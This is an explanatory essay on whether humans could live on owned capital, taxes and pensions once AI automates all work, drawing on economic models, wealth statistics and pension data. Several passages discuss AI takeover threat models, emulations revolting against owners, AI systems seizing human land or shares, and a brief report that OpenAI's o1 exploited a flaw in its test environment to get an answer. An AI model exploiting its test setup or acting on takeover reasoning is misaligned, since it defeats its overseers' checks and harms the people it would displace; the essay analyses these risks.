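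The superorganism would solve the problem of eviction for human investors, because its members would accept death. But they would do so out of loyalty to each other, not to the humans who owned the computers, and this would create another problem. Shulman notes that such a group could also start a war that destroyed nine tenths of its members, since it could use the spoils to replace them. Human owners would be safer with workers who were willing to be switched off and had no cause of their own, which is roughly what Caplan expects ems to be.

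### What carries over to other AI

Hanson's essay discusses ordinary robots separately and makes several of the same predictions for them. With robots, as with emulations, the economy might double every month, and people without assets, insurance or charity could starve. The fall in wages depends only on having workers that anyone can copy cheaply and that can do the available jobs. The speed argument also applies to robots, because it depends only on minds that run much faster than humans and a small, persistent risk that they will turn on their owners.

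Other parts of the scenario depend on ems being human. An AI that doesn't age or tire would have no reason to retire, so there might be no equivalent of the slow em retirees. It would not remember a human childhood or have human relatives, so it would lack the social ties that Hanson hopes would protect people. But it might not fear deletion either, in which case it would not have the Alices' motive for revolt. Caplan thinks the difference between ems and other AI would be modest, because firms would choose robot-like people to copy. Developers of ordinary AI would have to produce docility through training, since they cannot choose a docile person to scan.

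Hanson thinks today's institutions have a better chance of surviving if ems come first. Ems could fit into existing firms, professions and nations, whereas a direct change from humans to ordinary robots would be more jarring and more likely to replace existing social arrangements wholesale. Company shares and land titles are such arrangements, so by Hanson's reasoning, human investors' holdings will be at greater risk if ordinary AI arrives before ems, as now seems likely.

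## Arithmetic of need: would a tiny fraction of output be enough?

In the saving models and in Hanson's scenario, people get richer while their share of wealth shrinks towards zero. People need food, heat, shelter and medicine rather than a particular share of wealth. If these necessities stayed cheap, humanity could live well on a very small part of a very large economy.

### The sum in money

Paying each of 8 billion people $100,000 a year would take $800 trillion a year. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which would cover less than two months of these payments. The table shows how the share of output needed falls as the economy grows. Its dates assume growth of 18 per cent a year, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

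| Size of the economy | World output per year | Fraction needed for $100,000 each | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $120 trillion | 667% | 0 |
| 10 times | $1,200 trillion | 67% | 14 |
| 100 times | $12,000 trillion | 6.7% | 28 |
| 1,000 times | $120,000 trillion | 0.67% | 42 |

A tenfold expansion would not be enough, because under the same parameters, owners reinvest 56 per cent of output. Even if humans consumed all the rest, the economy would have to grow about fifteenfold. After a thousandfold expansion, though, humans could lose 99 per cent of output and still have more than $100,000 each.

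This assumes that everyone gets the same amount and that $100,000 still buys what it buys today. Transfers between people could correct an unequal division, but they couldn't help if the things people need became too expensive for humanity as a whole.

### The sum in energy

Prices change, but a watt is always a watt. The table gives approximate figures in terawatts, or trillions of watts.

| | Terawatts | Fraction of the Sun's output |
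|---|---|---|
| 8 billion human bodies, at 100 watts each | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All the energy humans use now | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 383 trillion | 1 |

Human energy use is about one part in 8,700 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if energy use grew in step with output, an economy 1,000 times as large would use 20,000 terawatts, more than a tenth of that sunlight. If that power came from fusion or from solar collectors in space, the added heat would have roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. So an economy rich enough to support everyone on less than 1 per cent of output could also make Earth uninhabitable, unless it used energy much more efficiently or moved most of its industry off Earth.

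Human needs look much larger when measured in land. Farming occupies more than a third of Earth's land, largely because crops and livestock turn so little sunlight into food. Technology could reduce the area needed. If factories could make food from electricity at an efficiency of, say, 10 per cent, feeding 8 billion people would take 8 terawatts, less than half the power humans already use.

### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

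In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against expecting superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He imagines AI systems building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. To leave a gap for Earth, they would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77.18. Arnault doesn't send strangers $77.18, since being able to afford the gift gives him no reason to make it. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion payments, far fewer than the number of things he could spend $77 on.

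The gains from trade do not by themselves give AIs a reason to leave humans a share of output. Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage implies that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything, but it assumes that both populations go on existing where they are. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the work required from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. If the more productive country could instead save two hours by taking its neighbour's land, it would do better to take the land.

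An AI could also be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky expects developers to treat such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. OpenAI once tested whether its o1 model could break into a piece of software, but the software failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the software that gave it the answer. This is some evidence that the model persists at a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want all the Sun's energy.

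### Owning a share and receiving one

Yudkowsky's argument is about the share of resources that AI systems would have to give to humans. But someone who owns $77 of shares in Arnault's company doesn't depend on his generosity for the dividend. Similarly, if humans owned the sunlight that reaches Earth and could enforce their title, the builders of a Dyson sphere would have to buy it, and humans could refuse to sell, regardless of what it was worth to the builders.

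The argument becomes relevant again if only the AI systems' own restraint protects the title. Beren thinks a small human share would be safer in one way, because AI systems would gain less by cooperating to take it. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, even a tiny gain would give them a reason to take it, so the share's small size would help protect it only if theft had consequences for them. If they depended on a shared body of law, as Hanson expects, gaining 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of their income would be a poor reason to break it.

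### Would slight concern for humans be enough?

Even if humans owned nothing, AI systems might care about them a little. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for humans at all would use up the Sun and the biosphere, and might also want to stop humans from building a rival. Replying to the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of world output is about $100 a year for all of humanity together. Human societies willingly spend much more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. Because the gain is so small, Christiano argues, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the extra resources. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's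 light, and the same fraction of today's world output would be about $54,000 a year, roughly one salary.

Another participant in the discussion answered the worry about rivals by saying that several superintelligent guards for every human would not cost much compared with keeping the human alive.

Yudkowsky accepts that a very small amount of care would be enough. But in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he says that creating it is as hard as creating complete care, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11. He and Soares also think it would have to be exactly the right kind of care. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine AI systems that set aside a billionth of the universe for people to get what they want. One version grants every wish,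 and humanity is destroyed when somebody wishes for it. Another counts all animals as nearly equal and builds a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous.

The Windows comparison seems too strong, because humans do care slightly about many weak creatures without being devoted to them. But the human example also supports the worry about what kind of care an AI would show. People neuter the pets they love, and many would remove parasites from nature if they could. An AI might similarly preserve humans in a form it preferred.

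The estimate of a tiny fraction also assumes that the AI systems already have the resources of at least a solar system. While their economy was confined to Earth, they would have only the sunlight that reaches Earth. If their energy use grew 18 per cent a year, it would reach that limit in about 55 years and the Sun's whole output in about 185 years. Slight concern for humans would therefore have to last through a period when sparing them took a much larger share of the AI systems' resources.

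Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes cases in which slight care might not be enough to keep humans alive. AI systems might be in a great hurry, or several of them might be in an industrial race that they couldn't agree to slow down, where keeping humans alive would take a substantial part of any one system's resources. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay expansion by about a month, which is negligible for a civilisation but could be decisive for one side in a war. He considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent.

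### Ten times the income, twenty times the price

People who securely own their share could still find it too small. Suppose human incomes rise tenfold while AI systems, bidding for the same land and power, drive food and energy prices up twentyfold. The table follows three invented households that buy the same amount of food and energy before and after.

| | Rich household | Middle household | Poor household |
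|---|---|---|---|
| Income before | $60,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Spent on food and energy before | $6,000 (10%) | $4,000 (40%) | $1,200 (60%) |
| Income after | $600,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the same food and energy after | $120,000 | $80,000 | $24,000 |
| Left for everything else | $480,000 | $20,000 | −$4,000 |

The poor household has ten times its old income and has to eat less, even if everything else it wants is free. A household can keep up its old consumption of necessities only if

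growth in income ÷ growth in the price of necessities ≥ fraction of income it used to spend on them

Here the left side is 10 ÷ 20, or 50 per cent. If prices later rose another tenfold and incomes only doubled, the left side would fall to 10 per cent, and the middle household would go hungry too.

Economic statistics might not reveal the problem, because if AI systems did most of the buying, average prices would mainly reflect the prices of chips and robots, which could be falling. Korinek (2018) notes in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* that the things machines need already get cheaper faster than the things humans need, so economic growth is faster when adjusted for the prices of what machines need.

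Such a rise in the price of necessities is far from certain, since technology may keep economising on land. If it does happen, people who own land will be better protected, as a result from Song's model shows. Once spending on machine-made goods has settled, and if everyone divides their remaining budget equally between land and other things, then

human share of land use = ½ × human share of other purchasing power + ½ × human share of land ownership

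If humans owned no land and had 1 per cent of all other purchasing power, they could afford to use 0.5 per cent of the land. If they also owned half the land, they would use 25.5 per cent of all land and rent the rest of theirs to AI systems. Similarly, a household that owned its fields and solar panels could ignore the price of food and power, while one that owned only chip shares would depend on their value keeping pace with the price of grain.

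### Korinek's two populations

Korinek's model explains why AI systems might keep bidding up the price of necessities. It treats humans and machines alike, as two populations that use up resources and supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same." Each population grows when its members receive more than they need for subsistence, and shrinks when they receive less. In the simplest version,

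*Y* = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ × *L*ₕ + *A*ₘ × *L*ₘ)^(1 − α)

*Y* is output and *T* is a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy. *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities, and the owners of *T* receive a fraction α of output.

Like Hanson's ems, machines that own none of *T* multiply until another one only just covers its upkeep, *s*ₘ. A human who does half as much work as a machine then earns half a machine's upkeep, so

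human wage = *s*ₘ × *A*ₕ ÷ *A*ₘ

Suppose a machine costs $10 a day to run and a human can do the same amount of work, so the human earns $10. If machines become ten times as productive with the same upkeep, the human wage falls to $1, which may not buy a day's food. But the formula implies that rent for the owners of *T* rises tenfold if α is a half.

The outcome therefore depends on who owns the fixed factor. At one extreme, which Korinek calls the human maximum, humans receive all the rent and machines get only their upkeep. He notes that one could describe these machines either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". This is the rentier future, in which better machines make humanity as a whole richer. At the other extreme, machines receive all the rent, and the economy still works without human customers.

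In between, the two populations are in what Korinek calls a Malthusian race, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it presses against the food supply. If machine productivity keeps growing, Korinek proves that human wages and the human population both tend to zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- humans stay at the human maximum, so machines have no property rights;
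- machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into what humans consume;
- machines need something that only human labour can help to produce.

Full automation rules out human labour as a lasting protection. The condition on fixed factors would require machines to leave farmland and sunlight alone, which seems unlikely while they remain on Earth. Growiec and colleagues note that an AI economy operating entirely in space could avoid this conflict. Otherwise only the human maximum is left, and any way AI systems could build up savings would move the economy away from it. The human population could decline without famine, because many couples could no longer afford the space to raise children.

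Korinek saw early signs of the race in 2018, including the high price of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley. He also pointed to technology companies, which absorb large amounts of resources while their shareholders have little control. That is weak evidence, because humans still own those companies and gain when their shares rise. The model is also pessimistic in treating *T* as fixed. Technology that doubled the food from each hectare would work like an increase in *T*. But humans would need such progress to continue indefinitely, because a machine's upkeep per unit of work can keep falling while the human body's needs hardly change.

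### Subsistence incomes and reservations

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests three remedies: paying humans a regular subsistence income, giving them restricted property rights in a "human reservation", and steering technological progress.

A subsistence income fixed in dollars would fail in the case worked out above. If food for a year costs $2,000 and a government promises everyone $10,000, a twentyfold rise in food prices would leave each person able to buy only a quarter of the food they need. The payment would have to track the price of food and heating, rather than an average that included computer chips. Technology could also reduce the cost, for instance by making food without farmland.

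A reservation avoids the price problem, because people would hold the land and energy themselves. Their right to sell would have to be restricted. If an AI system could earn more from a field than any human could, it would offer a price that few owners would refuse, and the seller's grandchildren would then have to buy food in a market dominated by AI systems. But a family that can't sell also can't use the field's rising value to pay for anything else. Song finds a similar trade-off, in which recipients are at least as well off with cash as with goods of equal value, but handing out goods directly is the cheapest way to guarantee that nobody's consumption falls below a set level.

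A reservation could need very little power. All present human energy use equals about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth. People would need much more than that if they also wanted forests, oceans and a natural climate. Most of the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in Yudkowsky's calculation would go to sustaining a living planet, which takes about 200,000 times as much power as the human bodies on it.

### Comfort and influence

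Suppose food stays affordable and the income arrives every month. In November 2025 Beren argued that most people might then lose little if humanity lost control of the world, because they have hardly any control now. An ordinary person's vote almost never decides an election, and somebody else could do their job. New technology arrives whether they want it or not. Most people are still reasonably happy, and find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies. Beren doubts they would care much whether the engineers and bankers who shape their lives were AI systems or human strangers.

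He adds that even a billionth of the stars would give humanity hundreds of galaxies. That figure counts most of the galaxies in the observable universe, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that only about 4 billion are within reach. A billionth of those would be about four galaxies, still far more than biological humans could need.

Beren's comparison is less convincing when applied to humanity as a whole. One customer has no effect on the price of bread, but bakers bake it because millions of customers will pay. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those states needed them. If so, people who have no influence individually owe much of their comfort to their collective influence. Full automation would remove the part of that influence that comes from work.

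*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people can hand over decisions without losing influence. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people want, could make better decisions for them and even increase their effective control. This is a good argument for delegating to AI systems that people can trust, but it doesn't apply to Beren's scenario, in which AI systems have varying goals and some support humans out of charity or habit.

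*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which predates Beren's essay, also holds that life could be excellent on meagre resources, but it counts the loss of influence as a serious harm. How much anyone can think depends on how much matter they have for computing, so humans with a small share could never grow into minds as powerful as the leading AI systems. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, a smaller stock of resources would also mean a shorter life. People who want to live roughly as they do now would not notice these limits, but those who hope their descendants will become something greater would lose most of what they hoped for.

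Even people who want only comfort have a practical reason to care about influence. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objected that the arrangement is fragile, since AI systems that valued humans slightly less would let them die out. Beren himself expects that intense competition among AI systems would slowly eliminate their spending on humans. If the price of food then doubled, people without influence would have no way to get their incomes raised.

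## Ownership data: which humans would receive the returns?

An equal share of future output would give each of 8 billion people a comfortable income, but owners receive income in proportion to what they own. Many people own almost nothing, and ownership is most concentrated in the assets that would probably gain most from automation.

### Who owns what now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person in a very large population has everything. If one person owns everything, the Gini is 0.75 in a group of four and 0.9 in a group of ten.

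Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They use the 2023 figures in the table to calculate a Gini of about 0.9 for publicly traded shares, but think the true value is well above that because ownership is also very unequal within the richest 1 per cent.

| American households, ranked by wealth | Share of all publicly traded stock | Average holding, compared with an equal division |
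|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | about a seventh |
| Poorest half | 1% | a fiftieth |

The bottom row has hardly changed since. In the first quarter of 2026 the poorest half held 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The richest 0.1 per cent held $13.3 trillion of them, 18 per cent more than a year earlier, according to its *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. The richest 1 per cent owned 31.7 per cent of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025. CBS News reports that this was the highest share since the series began in 1989, and about as much as the bottom 90 per cent owned together. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly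 to three years of stock market gains.

Many Americans own some stock, but most own little. A Gallup survey from April 2026, which The Motley Fool cites, found that 58 per cent of adults had shares or funds of some kind. They usually hold them through retirement accounts, which 54.9 per cent of families had in 2025, with a median value of $106,000 (Revell, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*, 2026). Only 19.0 per cent of families owned shares directly, and their typical holding was $30,000 (David Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). The median holding for the bottom half was $12,600 in 2022 (24/7 Wall St., *58% of Americans Own Stocks*, 2026), which presumably leaves out families with no shares.

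Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record, so income inequality should rise towards wealth inequality as the capital share rises towards 100 per cent. In the United States, which is more unequal than other developed countries, the income Gini would go from 0.42 to about 0.75 if everyone held some quantity of the same index fund. Because rich and poor own different things, they suggest a figure more like 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

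### Would small holdings be enough?

Barnett and colleagues expect even small amounts of capital to pay for a comfortable retirement, and they call a tenfold increase in output a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring. They don't say how small a holding they mean. Assets of $10,000 that grew tenfold along with output would be worth $100,000. At a 5 per cent return, they would pay $5,000 a year, far too little to retire on in a rich country at today's prices.

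The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), the latest edition of a survey it runs every three years, provides the data to repeat the calculation for actual families. The medians below are from its tables, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026).

| American families | Median net worth in 2025 | Yearly income at 5% after tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth |
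|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $1,700 | $850 | $8,500 |
| Renters | $10,600 | $5,300 | $53,000 |
| Under 35 | $33,000 | $16,500 | $165,000 |
| All families | $215,900 | $108,000 | $1.1 million |
| Top tenth by income | $3,669,900 | $1.8 million | $18 million |

For the typical American family, the claim holds after only a tenfold expansion, provided that all its wealth grows with the economy. The typical renter would need closer to a hundredfold expansion. About a third of American families rent, and half of those have less than $10,600, so even counting only renters, roughly one family in six has less than the $10,000 in the example, or barely more. Trammell and Patel say that a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth. The survey implies that the share is below an eighth, since half of the poorest quarter have more than $1,700, but a family with $1,700 is hardly better off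 than one with nothing. In poor countries, where many people own little besides a home and a plot of land, the claim would hold for far fewer people.

A return of 5 per cent may be too low. Machines in Korinek and Suh's simulations earn 40 per cent a year after depreciation, and at that rate the $100,000 would pay $40,000 a year. If output grew explosively, returns would probably also be high, so the two assumptions that favour small holders would tend to come true together.

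The timing is a more serious problem, because assets keep pace with the economy only while their owner leaves the returns invested. At 18 per cent a year, a tenfold expansion takes 14 years. A renter who lost her job at the start and spent $2,000 a month would use up $10,600 in less than six months. A small holding can therefore support people at the end of the expansion only if wages or benefits have supported them until then. Many families already have trouble paying their debts. According to Bureaucracy Times, the share who had fallen behind on a loan payment in the previous year rose from 12.2 per cent in the 2022 survey to 19.6 per cent in the 2025 survey.

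Barnett and colleagues rely on the state to support people with negligible capital. They calculate that if American tax revenue grew tenfold along with output, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. That is 30 times what the $10,000 holding would yield, so in their scenario the small holder lives almost entirely on a public pension. The calculation holds only if tax revenue rises as fast as output. Trammell and Patel point out that governments generally tax capital income at lower rates than wages, so a shift from wages to profits would shrink revenue relative to output unless governments changed the rates.

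### Houses and unlisted companies

The table treats every asset as if it grew with the economy, but much ordinary wealth probably would not. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel regard a cheap house as almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy. It plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The very rich might pay fortunes for the world's most beautiful beach, but they have no use for an ordinary family home outside Kansas City.

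Suppose a family has $40,000, half of it in a house and half in shares. If only the shares grow tenfold, the family ends up with $220,000, instead of the $400,000 it would have if the house did too. The shares then pay $10,000 a year. The house is also useful in a way its price doesn't capture, since a retired couple who own their home need less income than one that rents. But the owners can't use the house to buy food unless they sell it or borrow against it.

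Families with shares have already gained from AI. A record 33 per cent of American household wealth was in the stock market at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). These families would lose wealth if the AI-driven rally reversed. But a rentier who never has to sell shares depends mainly on dividends, which Trammell and Patel expect to rise with automation even if share prices fall.

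Ordinary savers have been unable to invest directly in some of the companies that stand to gain most. When Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025, the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in the AI developer xAI, but an American could not do so through a workplace retirement account. Savers did hold indirect stakes in some private developers through listed companies such as Microsoft, which owned part of them.

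Automation may strengthen the reason firms stay private. Much of an AI company's value lies in technology that outsiders can't assess and that would lose value if the company published it. Large investors can pay experts to investigate before they buy, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the same shares. Listing on a stock market is expensive, and worthwhile mainly because it raises money from many people. If a few people came to own nearly all wealth, a firm would gain little from reaching everyone else. AI could also have the opposite effect, by helping small savers value companies or pool their money.

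A stock market listing lets the public buy shares in a company, but the founders, employees and private backers keep the gains made while the public was excluded. New shareholders pay a price that already reflects expected profits.

### Small differences in returns

Even people who start with equal wealth will become unequal if some of them regularly earn higher returns. In Wossnig's simulation, each household has its own typical return, which persists for years. The table shows how the result changes with the spread of these returns across households, measured by their standard deviation.

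| Spread of returns between households | Wealth Gini | Share of wealth held by the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

The middle row uses a spread that matches estimates from real households. Some households in the simulation are better investors than others, but they need not be the ones that are already rich. In practice, large fortunes have an advantage. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. If research that costs $1 million a year adds 2 percentage points to a fund's return, it pays for itself only when the fund has more than $50 million. Over 50 years, a return of 7 per cent instead of 5 makes the final sum about 2.6 times as large.

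Automation could concentrate wealth even if everyone earned the same return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, model households that build up fortunes and occasionally lose everything, after which they start again on their wages. Automation increases the demand for capital. Because savers supply more only if they receive more for it, the return rises permanently:

return = *ρ* + *p* × *σ* × *α*

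Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *p* is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, *σ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, and *α* is the capital share after depreciation. If *p* is 4 per cent and *σ* is 2, the return exceeds *ρ* by 1.6 percentage points when capital receives a fifth of income, and by 4.8 when it receives three fifths. Fortunes that survive therefore grow faster. If everyone earns the same wage, the model implies that

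share of income going to the richest 1% = 0.01^(1 − *α*)

This comes to 2.5 per cent when *α* is 20 per cent, 16 per cent when it is 60, and 63 per cent when it is 90.

The simple model produces much less inequality at the top than real economies have, so Moll and colleagues add risky investments. In that version, the automation of routine jobs since 1980 generates about three quarters of the estimated rise in inequality among the highest American incomes. Under full automation, households that lost everything could no longer use wages to start again.

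### People who have not started saving

The table of family wealth shows that young families own much less than average, which matters less today than it would in an automated economy. People now save from their wages, live on the savings in old age, and leave behind capital that makes the next generation's work more productive. The young start with little but soon earn wages they can save from. Without wages, a young person's wealth would depend on how much their parents owned, how many children the parents had, and what fraction they passed on. If a couple with $400,000 left half of it to their four children, each child would receive $50,000.

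The children might also wait a long time to inherit. Trammell and Patel note that if people lived much longer and parents kept their capital until they died, someone could be many times richer in their last two or three decades than in all the years before. They think parents may respond by passing on more of their wealth during their lifetimes. This would help only children whose parents had wealth to pass on.

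### When the owners live abroad

In Wossnig's simulation of a country like Britain, which uses AI but doesn't own it, the foreign developer spends its licence fees on shares in local businesses. The developer's share of the country's capital stock peaks near 80 per cent and settles at about 70 per cent. That share is 82 per cent if the developer's pricing power grows with automation, and reaches 95 to 99 per cent if AI also takes over a growing part of total production.

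These percentages depend on the developer reinvesting all its income in the country. If it took all of it home as goods instead, it would eventually own none of the capital, but the country would invest less and its output would be about a quarter lower. Wossnig considers it realistic for the developer to reinvest half, so 70 per cent is the top of the range for the basic case and a poor forecast. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country would also slow the developer's purchases of capital.

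National statistics could make the foreign takeover look like progress towards equality. The wealth Gini among residents is 0.54 when the AI's owners live abroad and 0.60 when they live at home, because the country's figures leave out foreign owners who collect the licence fee.

### Why poor countries would stop catching up

Britain would at least enter this future with a large stock of capital. To catch up, poorer countries have relied instead on a large supply of workers who become much more productive when they get modern equipment and learn to use it.

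Two hypothetical countries illustrate what full automation would change. They have the same technology, but one has $200,000 of capital per person and the other has $10,000. If output per person is proportional to the square root of capital per person while machines still need workers, the rich country has 20 times the capital per person but only about 4.5 times the income, and an extra machine earns about 4.5 times as much in the poor country. Investors therefore have a strong reason to build factories in the poor country, and wages there rise when they do.

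Once machines can work alone, output is proportional to capital. The rich country now has 20 times the income, and an extra machine earns the same in both places. If both countries reinvest the same fraction of their income, the ratio stays at 20 to 1 indefinitely. Investors might still put robot factories in the poor country, but the profits would go to the owners abroad, and residents would receive only the taxes and rent the factories paid.

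Natural resources offer some countries another way to catch up. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But as long as resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, poor countries as a group could earn no more than that share from them, even if they owned them all. Many poor countries don't own their resources either. In South Africa, foreigners own about half.

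Barnett and colleagues count on the welfare state, but welfare states don't support people in other countries, and most people live outside the rich democracies. Unless richer countries shared their income, these people would have to buy capital while they still earned wages.

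## Pension evidence: how do people without work keep a claim on output now?

Owning capital when full automation arrived would help people only if they could keep it for life. Retired people are the largest group who already live on claims to what others produce. Most do no paid work, yet younger people grow their food, heat their homes and treat their illnesses. Hanson's hope that machines would leave retired humans in peace rests partly on how safe today's retirees are.

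### Claims on assets and claims on taxes

In *Reforming pensions* (2002), the economist Nicholas Barr starts with Robinson Crusoe, who could prepare for old age only by storing goods. Storage is expensive, and services such as a hip operation can't be stored. Everyone else exchanges part of what they produce now for a claim on what others will produce later. In a funded pension, workers pay into a fund that buys shares, bonds and other assets, then live on those assets in retirement. In a pay-as-you-go pension, the state taxes today's workers, pays the money to today's retirees and promises the workers the same treatment later.

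A pay-as-you-go pension balances when

*s* × *W* × *L* = *P* × *N*

If workers' contributions fund current pensions, the share of their wages they have to pay depends on the average pension relative to the average wage and on the number of pensioners per worker. With an average pension of 60 per cent of the average wage, workers have to pay about 20 per cent of their wages when there are 33 pensioners for every 100 workers, and about 31 per cent when there are 52.

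Barr argues that this arithmetic also applies to funded pensions, even though each retiree lives on their own savings. A small closed economy shows why. It has 100 retirees, who each have $400,000 in the bank and withdraw $20,000 a year, and 200 workers, who save a third of their earnings. A "basket" is everything one person needs for a comfortable year, and each worker produces one and a half baskets. The other columns show what happens if the next generation of workers is half as large.

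| | 200 workers | 100 workers | 100 workers, twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baskets produced | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Price of a basket | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Each retiree's withdrawal | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Baskets per retiree | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Baskets per worker | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The retirees have the same bank balance in all three columns, but in the middle one it buys only half of what they planned. Holding shares would not have protected them, because they would have tried to sell $2 million of shares a year to workers who were saving only $1 million, and the shares would have sold for half the expected price. Barr concludes that how much the economy produces after people retire matters more to them than whether their pensions are funded or pay-as-you-go.

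This is encouraging for a fully automated economy, which would resemble the last column and would not run short of output for lack of working-age people. But retirees today sell their assets to younger people who are saving for their own old age. If all humans were retired, one person could still sell shares to another, but humanity as a whole could sell only to AI systems, and every such sale would reduce the human share of capital. To avoid that, humans would have to live on dividends and rent. Governments would also have to fund pay-as-you-go pensions by taxing capital, because *W* × *L* would shrink to a negligible part of the economy.

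Barr also discusses how an ageing country can gain by investing in a younger one. British workers could buy Australian factories and later live on the output, as long as the Australians didn't all retire at the same time. The ideal country to invest in has a young population and sells things that pensioners want. By that standard an AI economy would be an excellent investment, because its workforce would never retire. But British pensioners can't vote in Australia, and they depend on its courts to recognise their ownership.

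Barr argues that both kinds of pension need an effective government. A pay-as-you-go pension fails if the state can't collect taxes, and a funded pension fails if the state can't prevent fraud. Savers can't easily prevent fraud themselves. At a conference on regulating British pensions, a professor of finance concluded that even she was not a well-informed member of her own scheme. Human owners would have the same difficulty preventing fraud by AI fund managers.

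### How large the claims are

Pension plans in the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD held $63.1 trillion in assets at the end of 2024, according to the OECD's *Assets earmarked for retirement*. That was 95 per cent of those countries' combined yearly output, up from 87 per cent two years earlier. The pensions magazine IPE reports a preliminary figure of $70.3 trillion for the end of 2025.

Public pensions cost 8.8 per cent of output in the average country in 2023–24, and the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* projects that this will rise to 10.0 per cent by 2050. For comparison, assets worth 95 per cent of output would yield 4.8 per cent of output a year at a return of 5 per cent. Countries combine public pensions and assets in very different proportions.

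| Country | Assets in pension plans, as a share of yearly output | Public pension spending, as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 206% | 8.7% |
| United States | 153% | 5.2% |
| United Kingdom | 78% | 7.6% |
| Italy | 12% | 15.5% |
| Poland | 8% | 10.4% |
| Hungary | 5% | 7.9% |

The average OECD country had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025). It had 33 in 2025 and will probably have 52 in 2050. In other words, there are now about three people of working age for each older person, and there will soon be fewer than two. (Some people work past 65 and many younger adults don't work, so this is only a rough measure of retirees per worker.)

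### Three governments that took pension savings

Argentina introduced private pension accounts in 1994. By September 2008 the accounts held about $30 billion, or 9.4 per cent of the country's yearly output, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The managers had invested 60 per cent of this money in federal government securities. In late October, during the global financial crisis, the government announced that it would abolish the accounts, and Congress agreed about a month later. Bertranou, Cetrángolo and colleagues (2018) report in *Pension Privatization and Reversal of Pension Reforms in Argentina* that the head of the fund managers' association learned of the plan from the newspapers, and they put the amount transferred to the state at $25.5 billion.

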